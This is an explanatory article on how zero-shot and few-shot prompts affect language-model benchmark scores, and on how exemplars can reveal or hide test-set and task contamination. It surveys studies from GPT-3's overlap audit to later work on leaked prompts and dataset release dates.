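# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting in benchmark evaluation, and what examples in the prompt reveal or hide about contamination

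## Zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a language model's score on it is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. The evaluator turns each question into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The prompt can contain the question alone, add an instruction, or put several solved examples before the question. Researchers call each solved example an exemplar, or a "shot". A few-shot prompt contains a small number of exemplars, and an "8-shot" score comes from prompts with eight. A zero-shot prompt contains none, though it may contain an instruction.

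The choice between zero-shot and few-shot prompts can change a score by tens of percentage points. Examples in the prompt can also help reveal contamination or hide it. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where benchmarks circulate, so a high score may reflect questions, or kinds of question, that were in the model's training data.

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They compared prompts with no exemplars, with one, and with as many as would fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed, so any gain from the exemplars lasted only while they were in the prompt. They considered the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know from an instruction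 alone what form the answer should take. Their example was a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which doesn't specify what the table should include.

### One question, three prompts

Take an invented grade-school problem about a baker, whose answer is 15. A zero-shot version might look like this:

```
Question: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, then sells
9 rolls. How many rolls are left?
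Answer: Let's think step by step.
```

The last sentence is a zero-shot primer, a short instruction that asks for reasoning without showing any. A second version drops the primer and adds two exemplars that give only the answers:

```
Question: A bus carries 12 people. 5 get off and 3 get on.
How many people are on the bus?
Answer: The answer is 10.
```

Question: Lena buys 3 packs of 8 pencils and gives away 4.
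How many pencils does she have?
Answer: The answer is 20.

Question: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, then sells
9 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Answer:
```

In the third version the same two exemplars include their working:

```
Question: A bus carries 12 people. 5 get off and 3 get on.
How many people are on the bus?
Answer: 12 - 5 = 7 people stay on. 7 + 3 = 10. The answer is 10.
```

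Question: Lena buys 3 packs of 8 pencils and gives away 4.
How many pencils does she have?
Answer: 3 packs of 8 make 24 pencils. 24 - 4 = 20. The answer is 20.

Question: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, then sells
9 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Answer:
```

Only the baker question counts towards the score. The working in the exemplars is a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and is meant to prompt the model to write its own. Evaluators still use similar prompts. The few-shot template in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines two of them, with worked exemplars first and the step-by-step primer after the test question.

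The worked exemplars came first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight by hand and tried them on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the problems when the exemplars gave only answers and 56.9% when they included reasoning. To test whether the extra text alone explained the gain, the researchers had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or give the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did better than answer-only exemplars.

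Wei and colleagues gave no zero-shot baseline. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) supplied one in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, and found that the single sentence "Let's think step by step" produced most of the improvement that the eight exemplars did. Their GSM8K results for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, were as follows.

| Prompt | Exemplars | GSM8K accuracy |
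|---|---|---|
| Question without primer | 0 | 10.4% |
| Answer-only exemplars | 8 | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0 | 40.7% |
| Exemplars with reasoning | 8 | 48.7% |

The wording of the primer had a large effect on accuracy. On MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set, accuracy was 78.7% with the full sentence, 57.5% with "Let's think" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." The shot count doesn't specify the wording or other details that can affect the score. Wei and colleagues had reported 46.9% on GSM8K with the same eight exemplars and a model of the same name, nearly two points below the figure in the table.

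### Why some models need exemplars

A base model has learned only to continue text. After a bare question, it might plausibly produce an answer, a second question or the next line of a worksheet. If the prompt first shows two questions answered with "The answer is" and a number, the most likely continuation after a new question is that phrase and another number. The examples establish both the task and the format of the answer. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the standard settings for base models as five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and eight for GSM8K.

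Much of the benefit of exemplars comes from their format, at least in classification tasks. In the experiments of *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), performance fell only marginally when random labels replaced the correct ones in the exemplars. Models still gained from seeing which labels were possible, what sort of input to expect and how the exemplars were laid out. Kojima and colleagues saw something similar when they put worked exemplars from a multiple-choice test of common sense in front of mathematics questions. These unrelated exemplars delivered more than half of the improvement that proper ones did on a multiple-choice algebra benchmark, but about an eighth on MultiArith, where the answer is a number.

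An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, using data that includes many questions without examples, each followed by a direct answer. An instruction can therefore replace the exemplars in a prompt. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) describes zero-shot prompts as the typical way to test such models, and Lambert places the general switch to them between the summer of 2024 and early 2025.

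Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked examples in the prompt improve on a zero-shot instruction. For strong instruction-tuned models, such as the larger ones in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, eight examples generally did no better than the zero-shot instruction on two mathematics benchmarks, and often did worse. Replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" made little difference for the largest model. Older or smaller models, such as LLaMA2-7B, did gain substantially from examples. The study excluded base models because they often repeated themselves or ignored the instruction in preliminary trials.

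That last observation does not hold for every base model. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 97.7% of GSM8K problems with no exemplars and 93.0% with eight. The small Llama 3 base model still improved with exemplars, from 56.7% to 73.9%. With no exemplars, some base models beat their instruction-tuned versions, by more than 30 points in the largest case. The measure was generous, since a problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded, and the base models used a special sampling method that forces each attempt to start with a different word. The result therefore shows that some recent base models can reach the answer without exemplars, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so in a single ordinary attempt.

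Instruction-tuned models add a complication, the chat template. This is the set of special tokens and role labels that put a message in the format the model was tuned on, including markers for where the user's turn starts and stops. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) applies the template wherever a model has one, and it asks instruction-tuned models a direct question but gives base models a statement to complete. Evaluators can put exemplars into the template as earlier turns of the conversation, or skip the template and send everything as plain text, so two "8-shot" scores may come from quite different inputs. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) uses both methods in one evaluation, with the four exemplars for a competition-mathematics benchmark given as earlier turns and the eight for GSM8K as plain text.

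### Extracting the answer

Answer extraction is the rule a program uses to find the final answer in a model's prose output. For GSM8K, the program in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) searches first for a number after four hash marks, then for a number in a LaTeX box, then for the words "the answer is". If it finds none of these, it takes the last number that stands alone. Kojima and colleagues queried the model a second time, feeding back its reasoning with the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and kept the first number that followed.

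Any such rule can miss a correct answer. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems but phrases 15 of its correct answers in a way the program cannot parse. If unparsed answers count as wrong, which is the usual practice, the model scores 75. If the prompt then includes two exemplars, each ending in "The answer is" and a number, and the model copies that ending, the program finds every answer and the score rises to 90. The few-shot prompt appears to help the model solve 15 more problems, although the model still solves 90.

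Cheng and colleagues found that common evaluation scripts for GSM8K took the last number in the output as the answer, but models given a zero-shot instruction tended to box the answer and sometimes wrote more afterwards. In one case, the script recorded 12 when the model had boxed the correct answer, 6. After they corrected the script, the zero-shot prompt scored above the few-shot prompts instead of below them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how much rigid extraction lowered scores across 36 models. Llama-3 70B gave unparsable output on more than 60% of open-form mathematics questions, and rigid extraction lowered its score by about 30 points. The choice of prompt for the extraction step can matter even more. In a zero-shot test by Kojima and colleagues on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the plain prompt "The answer is" scored 54.3%, while a prompt tailored to the answer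 format scored 12.7%.

Some evaluators now report extraction failures separately. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts them as incorrect but keeps them in a different category from wrong answers. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and outputs, claims no accuracy gain where the program could parse fewer than 95% of the answers to the uncompressed version.

For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options instead of extracting an answer from its output. Evaluators usually use log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.7, and a probability of 0.05 has a log-probability of about −3, so values closer to zero mean more confidence.

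### Two kinds of contamination

Test-set contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that saw the baker problem with its solution during training may simply recall "15". Task contamination is the presence of training examples for the benchmark's task in that data. GSM8K, for instance, has a training set of solved problems, separate from the test problems. A model trained on that set may never have seen a test question, but it has seen problems of exactly the same type. Li and Flanigan (2024) drew this distinction in *Task Contamination*. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) offer an intuition for why it matters in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, but a model that has seen ten thousand may need little more than pattern completion to solve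 the next one.

Task contamination need not involve misconduct. Lambert describes the GSM8K training set as good data, and training on it as a rational choice for a laboratory that does not track its GSM8K score. The problem is how the result is labelled. Li and Flanigan call an evaluation zero-shot only if the model has seen no examples of the task anywhere, including in training, so a model contaminated with a task cannot have a zero-shot score on it. Brown and colleagues counted only the demonstrations in the prompt, and deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from them or recognises it from training. Their usage is more practical because anyone can count the examples in a prompt, while few outsiders can search the training data. However, "zero-shot" in this sense does not indicate what the model has already seen.

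Examples in the prompt reveal contamination when adding, removing or replacing them changes a score or a likelihood in a way best explained by the model having already seen the benchmark data. They hide contamination when they make a model that saw the data hard to distinguish from one that didn't.

Few-shot scores can hide or help reveal that a model trained on a benchmark, depending on whether zero-shot scores are published with them. In a hypothetical example, Model A trained on a benchmark's training set and Model B did not. With a zero-shot prompt, A scores 82 and B scores 64; with eight exemplars, both score 84. Publishing only the 8-shot scores hides the difference, because the exemplars gave B the task and format that A had already learned in training. Publishing both sets provides a clue, since the exemplars raised B's score by 20 points and A's by only 2. But there is another obvious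 explanation, which is that B may have solved as many problems as A in the zero-shot test and phrased its answers in a way the scoring program could not parse. Reading B's outputs and counting the correct answers the program missed would show how much of the gap could still be due to training.

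## GPT-3 and after: when the examples come from the benchmark

Solved examples for a benchmark are easiest to find in the benchmark itself. Many benchmarks have a training set that developers may train on, a development set for trying out settings, and a test set for the final score. Brown and colleagues took most of GPT-3's examples from the training sets, so its prompts contained benchmark material but usually no test questions. Later researchers studied what happens when that separation fails, and when the prompts end up in a model's training data.

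### Where GPT-3's exemplars came from

For most benchmarks, Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of prompt examples for each test question. GPT-3's input could hold only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), so the number of examples that fit depended on their length. More examples usually helped, but not always. Where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, they tried a few numbers of examples on the development set and used the best one for the test. "Few-shot" in the GPT-3 results therefore means a tuned number of examples that varies between benchmarks.

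The researchers included the one-shot setting because people often receive tasks as an instruction with a single example. Those who hire online workers to write a dataset, for instance, commonly show them one demonstration. The researchers thought that one-shot scores, and sometimes zero-shot scores, gave the fairest comparison with human performance.

Some benchmarks had no training set. For LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, the prompt examples came from the development set. The Penn Treebank, an old collection of text used to measure how well a model predicts the next word, doesn't divide clearly into separate examples, so GPT-3 has only a zero-shot result on it. The Winograd benchmark is a single set of 273 short texts in which the model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, so the prompt examples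 came from the same set as the test questions.

### The overlap audit

OpenAI tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text. It searched for runs of 13 words that the training text shared with any development or test set. It cut out each match along with a 200-character window around it, and discarded a document if the cuts split it into more than ten pieces. It ignored runs that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate. However, a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

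Brown and colleagues instead estimated how much the remaining overlap had affected the scores. They flagged a test question if it shared a run of words with any training document. For ordinary text, the run had to be 8 to 13 words long, depending on the benchmark. They then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged questions, the "clean" subset, with its score on the whole benchmark. A lower clean score would suggest that contamination had inflated the result.

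The rule flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed on the clean subset. It flagged more than 90% of the questions in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. When the researchers inspected those matches, they found that the training text contained the source passages but not the questions and answers. Since the prompt includes the passage, a model gains little from having seen it before. For four benchmarks built from Wikipedia, and for the Children's Book Test, nearly everything was in the training text, so the researchers couldn't extract a reliable clean subset and withheld the results.

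The results on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, were harder to interpret. GPT-3 answered 89.9% of the flagged questions correctly and 79.3% of the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop on the clean subset, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were easier, perhaps because the people who wrote them had copied from web pages. They couldn't prove this, so they marked the PIQA results with an asterisk.

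The Winograd results also have an asterisk. The main text of the GPT-3 paper puts the share of flagged items at 45%, but its detailed results list 164 of 273, or 60%. The researchers confirmed by hand that 132 items were in the training text, though in a different format from the prompts. GPT-3 scored 90.2% on the flagged items and 86.2% on the clean ones. But with only 109 clean items, the standard error of the clean score is about 3 points, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect of contamination.

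GPT-3's results include both the scores at each setting and the share of flagged questions, which allows a rough check of the expectation that contaminated models gain little from exemplars.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% | 60% |
| LAMBADA | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 43% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 21% |
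| ARC (Challenge) | 51.4% | 53.2% | 51.5% | 3% |
| Winogrande | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.7% | 0% |

Winograd and Winogrande, a harder benchmark of the same type, fit the expectation that exemplars help less when a benchmark overlaps with the training data. Exemplars made almost no difference on Winograd, where overlap was heavy, and added 7.5 points on Winogrande, where there was none. But ARC, a set of school science questions, showed no few-shot gain despite very little overlap, and LAMBADA gained 10 points despite a lot of overlap. LAMBADA's exemplars showed the model that the answer had to be exactly one word, which it could not otherwise tell. GPT-3's Winograd score was already close to estimated human performance, which left little room for improvement. A small gain from exemplars is therefore weak evidence of contamination by itself.

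The audit covered development and test questions but not the training sets that supplied most of the few-shot exemplars. GPT-3 may therefore have trained on many solved examples of the same tasks, which is the task contamination that Li and Flanigan later studied. The comparison between flagged and clean questions also used few-shot prompts, so it can't show whether memorized text helped more without exemplars.

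In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google researchers repeated the audit for a model with a training corpus almost five times larger. They marked their results on PIQA and ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with asterisks because the clean scores were more than 1% below the overall scores. Both tasks ask for the best continuation of a sentence, so a model could benefit from having seen the complete sentence in training. They also repeated OpenAI's warning that the clean questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

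### When one example lowers the score

Exemplars can also affect an answer through their content. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on French-to-English translation with two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. Their "simple colon" prompt had only the names of the languages, each followed by a colon. With one exemplar, it would look like this invented case:

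```
French: Le train est en retard.
English: The train is late.

French: Où est ma valise ?
English:
```

They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human reference. They also tried to reproduce the format's results from the GPT-3 paper.

| Prompt and model | No exemplars | One exemplar | Ten exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple colon, Babbage | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
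| Simple colon, Curie | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| GPT-3 paper's format, Babbage | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-3 paper's format, Curie | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |

With the simple colon prompt, adding one example lowered both models' scores by more than 5 points, and ten examples only brought them back to about their scores with none. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the models had treated the single example as part of a continuing story. In the invented case above, a model might write about a suitcase left on a late train instead of translating the question. They called this "semantic contamination", which is unrelated to contaminated training data. Ten unrelated sentences make it much clearer that the examples are independent.

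"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) concluded that exemplars mainly help a model locate a task it has already learned. Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach a model French, and Curie translated better with a simple colon prompt and no exemplars than with ten exemplars in the GPT-3 paper's format. Babbage did not show the same pattern, scoring 23.5 with the colon prompt and 25.1 with the ten exemplars. The study also covered only one translation task, and its reproduction scored well below OpenAI's published results. With one exemplar, OpenAI had reported 31.4 for the model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie, but they measured 24.1. They thought that changes to OpenAI's service or unknown settings might explain the difference.

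One exemplar also lowered GPT-3's score on LAMBADA, from 76.2% to 72.5%. Brown and colleagues suggested a different reason, that models need several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank pattern. The zero-shot prompt didn't use that pattern, so the change of format may explain part of the drop.

### Test questions in the exemplar pool

If an exemplar's content can influence the answer, an exemplar related to the test question could affect the score. This risk is greatest when the exemplars and test questions come from the same set, as they did for Winograd.

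Winograd items generally come in pairs that differ by a word or two. In a well-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big in one version and too small in the other. "It" refers to the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. If one version appears as an exemplar with its answer, a model could in principle work out the other by elimination, though a model that copied the answer would get it wrong. If every item has one partner and the evaluator draws 10 exemplars at random from the other 272 items, about one test question in 27 would have its partner in the prompt. With 50 exemplars, it would be nearly one in five. Brown and colleagues don't mention excluding partners when they describe how they sampled exemplars. Any effect was probably small, since GPT-3 scored only 0.3 points higher with few-shot prompts than with none.

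Evaluation software can prevent the simplest version of this problem, in which a test question appears among its own exemplars. *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation*, from the model-training software company MosaicML, includes a function that appears to draw exemplars from the dataset under evaluation but skips the current question. Because the function identifies that question by its position in the dataset, it could still select a second copy elsewhere in the dataset or a Winograd partner.

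Many researchers use a different program, lm-evaluation-harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, whoever sets up a benchmark can choose which part of the dataset supplies the exemplars. By default the program samples them at random, but it can also take the first few or use a list written into the configuration. The reference doesn't specify what the program does when a benchmark has only a test set, so anyone checking whether test questions could have served as exemplars has to look at that benchmark's configuration and code. Writing exemplars by hand, as Wei and colleagues did for their chain-of-thought prompts, avoids the problem.

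Some reading-comprehension tests deliberately include related questions in the prompt. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used benchmarks in which several questions share one passage. They put the passage and the earlier questions, with their answers, into the prompt and scored only the last question. This is reasonable for a test of conversation, where later questions build on earlier ones. But the model can use the earlier answers, so the score measures something different from a score on a single question with the same passage.

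### Near-duplicates and given-away answers

Keeping the training and test sets separate doesn't help if they contain nearly the same question. Suppose a training set of 8,000 problems includes one about a gardener who fills 4 trays with 6 seedlings each and gives away 9. The answer is 15, as in the baker problem in the first section. An evaluator who picks eight examples at random has a one in 1,000 chance of including it.

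Some evaluators instead choose the exemplars most relevant to each question, a method that Reynolds and McDonell mentioned in 2021. Typically, a program converts every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selects the training questions whose numbers are closest to those of the test question. The gardener problem would probably be selected first, and the model could copy its answer. Finding a solved copy is useful in a product that answers customers' questions, but a benchmark score would then partly measure how many near-duplicates the search had found.

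Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested the extreme case, in which the exemplar is the test question itself. They ran 11 open models on all 14,042 questions of MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice. One version of the prompt included the test question with its correct answer, and another included it with a wrong answer. They also tried five trivial questions written by GPT-4 as exemplars, and five questions from a different subject. The table below shows results for three of the base models, and its last two rows are for prompts with a single exemplar.

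| Exemplars in the prompt | Llama-2-7b | Mistral-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| Five trivial questions | 42.8% | 58.5% | 72.3% |
| Five from another subject | 44.1% | 59.6% | 73.9% |
| Five from the same subject | 45.9% | 62.4% | 76.4% |
| Test question, wrong answer | 24.3% | 19.5% | 32.1% |
| Test question, correct answer | 61.0% | 97.5% | 99.1% |

Trivial questions, which convey only the format, made little difference, as expected when the scoring method doesn't require the model to phrase an answer. Questions from the same subject raised these three models' scores by about 3 to 4 points over zero-shot, but much of that gain disappeared when the questions came from another subject. So on this benchmark, the content of ordinary examples mattered somewhat more than their format.

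Putting the correct answer in the prompt had a far larger effect, raising Mistral-7B from 62.4% with ordinary exemplars to 97.5%. With the wrong answer in the prompt, it fell to 19.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have copied the wrong answer even when it could otherwise have found the right one. The extent of copying varied by model. Llama-2-7b reached only 61.0% with the correct answer in the prompt, while its chat version reached 87.8%.

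These differences changed the models' ranking. The eleven models form 55 pairs, and the same model stayed ahead in at least 51 of them when the exemplars came from another subject. When a one-exemplar prompt contained the correct answer, this was true of only 27 pairs. A leak of this kind would therefore raise every score and also favour models that copy readily from the prompt.

Alzahrani and colleagues had not seen such leaks in existing benchmarks, and presented them as a possible source of error. Near-duplicates would also have a weaker effect than exact copies, because the model would have to detect the similarity and adapt the answer where the details differ. The size of this difference depends on the model and on how similar the questions are, and the experiment didn't test it.

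The answer letters in a prompt can also convey information about the benchmark. MMLU supplies five fixed examples for each subject. In high school statistics, four of the five answers are D, and D is also correct for 102 of the 216 test questions, so a model biased toward D by the prompt would score higher. In elementary mathematics, four of the five answers are B, but B is correct for only 97 of the 378 test questions, about as many as expected by chance.

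Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether models follow such patterns by giving all five exemplars the same answer letter. They reported large drops, but they had compared scores on three difficult subjects with a baseline for all of MMLU. Most of the effect disappears when the scores are compared with the five-exemplar baseline for the same three subjects. Of the 44 combinations of model and letter, 41 were within 5 points of that baseline, and many differences of that size could be due to chance because there were only 300 questions. The largest change was in Llama-2-7b's score, which fell from 33.3% to 22.0% when every exemplar had the answer A.

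The effect was much larger when the researchers also moved the correct answer of every test question to that letter. Mistral-7B's score on these subjects rose from its usual 41.0% to 77.0% with A throughout, while Yi-6B's fell from 40.7% to 18.3% with C throughout. Models also favour certain letters without any examples in the prompt, so the pattern in the examples can't explain all of these changes.

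### Published prompts as training data

Researchers publish their prompts so that others can reproduce their results, and fixed prompts spread widely. For example, Zhou and colleagues reused the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had published for GSM8K. Text collected from the web may include these prompts, often in files that also contain benchmark questions. A model trained on them would have learned from the exact text that precedes each test question.

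Zhou and colleagues simulated such a leak by further training four language models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on benchmark data. In one version, they used the training sets of all the benchmarks in the study. In the next, they added the test prompts, which were the task descriptions and exemplars that the evaluation would use. Finally, they added the test questions themselves, as an extreme case for reference. The results below are for LLaMA-2-7B, the largest of the four models, on three of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

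| Additional training data | MMLU, five exemplars | GSM8K, worked exemplars | HellaSwag, no exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 13.0% | 55.3% |
| Training sets | 52.2% | 23.9% | 61.1% |
| Training sets and test prompts | 56.0% | 30.2% | 61.2% |
| Training sets, test prompts and test sets | 96.3% | 37.6% | 99.5% |

Training on the prompts added 3.9 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, but almost nothing on HellaSwag. Across all seven question-answering benchmarks run without exemplars, the prompts lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average by about a point. OpenLLaMA, with 3 billion parameters, gained 3.5 points on MMLU and 8.7 on GSM8K from the prompts, while its average on the seven zero-shot benchmarks hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that few-shot prompts are long and distinctive, so a model gains more from having seen their layout than from having seen the layout of a zero-shot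 prompt, which may contain little besides the question.

The training sets had a larger effect than the prompts in most cases. Zhou and colleagues emphasised that after training on the prompts, phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA by 55.8% to 53.0% on a reading-comprehension test. But phi-1.5 had already reached 54.4% from the training sets alone. The training sets seem to have taught a general skill as well as particular facts. After training only on MMLU's official training set, which is in English, LLaMA-2-7B went from 37.7% to 78.1% on a Chinese multiple-choice test. It can't have memorised the Chinese questions from that data, so it probably learned how to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, since the set includes many of them.

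The same training reduced LLaMA-2-7B's score on another benchmark, GSM8K, from 13.0% to 2.4%. Training on the test set also helped less on GSM8K than on any other benchmark in the table, perhaps because the model had to write out its reasoning instead of choosing an option. A high score on one benchmark and unexpectedly low scores on others might be a sign of contamination, though a developer could avoid the losses by mixing the benchmark data into a large general corpus.

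The simulation probably exaggerates the effect of a real leak. Its models trained on concentrated benchmark data at the end of training, whereas a prompt file scraped from the web would be a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens. No model trained on the prompts alone, so the results don't show whether a leaked prompt file would help a model that had not also seen the training sets.

Alzahrani and colleagues found a possible sign that benchmark data had leaked into the training of Yi-6B. The model ranked third of their 11 on MMLU, but dropped to seventh or eighth when they replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols or scored each option without showing the others. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7b, which are similar in size, moved by no more than two places in any of the tests. Yi-6B may have adapted to the benchmark's usual layout during training, but the researchers couldn't check because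 its training data was not public.

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so their exact scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later work, including experiments by Cheng and colleagues, suggests that ordinary exemplars matter less to stronger models, which makes those models less likely to gain much from having memorized a published prompt. These results may not apply to exemplars that contain the answer to the test question, because a model can ignore unhelpful examples and still copy a useful one.

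*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) trained BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on text from the test sets of 25 classification tasks, without the answers. For comparison, it trained the same models on separate text of the same kind. It found no evidence that using the test text inflated scores in either few-shot or zero-shot tests. This fits OpenAI's experience with reading comprehension, where GPT-3 had seen the passages but not the questions and answers. For classification tasks at least, leaked test inputs seem much less serious without the answers than with them.

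## Datasets from before and after training: the task contamination study

A model can't have trained on a dataset that didn't exist when its developer collected the training text. Li and Flanigan used this fact to look for task contamination in models whose training data they couldn't inspect. If models do much better on datasets released before their training text was collected than on later ones, part of the reason may be that the text included solved examples of the older tasks. This comparison needs only each dataset's release date and each model's cutoff, the date its training text ends, whereas OpenAI's audit of GPT-3 required access to the training text itself.

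### Twelve models and sixteen datasets

Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI: the original GPT-3, three later versions (text-davinci-001 to 003), and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their cutoffs ran from October 2019 to September 2021. The other seven were open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and cutoffs between February 2019 and August 2022. Two of these, Alpaca and Vicuna, were LLaMA models further trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

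All 16 datasets in the main comparison were classification tasks, in which the model picks a label from a fixed set. Nine date from 2009 to 2019 and belong to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or whether one sentence follows from another. The other seven date from 2021 to 2023 and include statements about legal wills, metaphors in news headlines and the policy stance of the US Federal Reserve. Pairing each of the 12 models with each dataset gives 192 pairs. The dataset came out before the model's cutoff in 136 of them and after it in 56.

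For each pair, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common label. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the most common answer is correct for 62.2% of the questions, so a model has to score above that to count as a success. They counted successes instead of averaging accuracies so that a few datasets with very large differences wouldn't dominate the result. The counts below are calculated from their detailed results and treat a tie as a failure.

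| Models and prompt | Beat the baseline, dataset before cutoff | Beat the baseline, dataset after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| All models, zero-shot | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| All models, few-shot | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| OpenAI models, zero-shot | 38 of 54 (70%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| OpenAI models, few-shot | 48 of 54 (89%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| Open models, zero-shot | 29 of 82 (35%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
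| Open models, few-shot | 43 of 82 (52%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

Some of these successes are tiny. WNLI, a dataset of pronoun puzzles, has only 71 test questions, and text-davinci-003 beat the baseline by three questions. The researchers therefore repeated the count with only the scores that were significantly above the baseline in a t-test at the 99% level, and the gap remained. The difference between the two groups of pairs was also significant at that level in a Mann–Whitney U test, for both kinds of prompt. However, the Mann–Whitney test assumes independent observations, and these 192 pairs reuse the same 16 datasets, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

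Exemplars helped on both sides of the cutoff, and the gap between older and newer datasets grew from 37 to 45 percentage points. This differs from the hypothetical case of Models A and B in the first section, where exemplars closed the gap between a model that had trained on the task and one that hadn't. Either a few exemplars were a poor substitute for training on these tasks, or something other than training caused the gap.

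Some of the failures probably came from answers in the wrong format. On SST-2, the film-review dataset, the original GPT-3 scored 0.3% without exemplars and 91.7% with them. Guessing between the two labels would get about half right, so a score near zero almost certainly means that GPT-3's output didn't match either label. The same problem affected the newer datasets. In 14 of the 30 pairs of an open model and a dataset from after the model's training cutoff, zero-shot accuracy was below 20%, which is worse than guessing. Seeing the task in training would help a model get the format right, but so would general training in following instructions.

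### Whether the newer datasets were harder

Newer datasets may be harder than older ones, so Li and Flanigan left out two tasks known to be hard for language models, one of which was GSM8K. They also looked at smaller models' accuracy on each remaining dataset after fine-tuning, meaning further training on that dataset's own examples. This accuracy had no relationship with the dataset's release year (R² = 0.001).

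This control is useful but not sufficient. Fine-tuned accuracy measures how hard a task is for a model trained on many solved examples, but the study needed a measure of how hard it is for a model that has seen few or none, which can be very different. Most web text about films makes its sentiment obvious, but whether a legal will supports a given statement may depend on conventions that a model can only learn from the dataset's examples. On NLI4Wills, the legal dataset, only one of 24 scores beat the baseline (LLaMA's few-shot score, by 1.2 points), even though four of the models had cutoffs after the dataset's release.

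Only four of the sixteen datasets fall before the cutoff for some models and after it for others. These are NLI4Wills, StrategyQA, and two sets of political news sentences from the NewsMTSC collection. The nine GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets predate every model's cutoff, and the three newest datasets came after every cutoff. For these twelve, which account for 144 of the 192 pairs, the comparison is simply between old and new datasets. On StrategyQA and the two NewsMTSC sets, models with later cutoffs beat the baseline in 7 of 24 pairs with zero-shot prompts and 16 of 24 with few-shot prompts. Models with earlier cutoffs beat it in 2 of 12 pairs with either kind of prompt.

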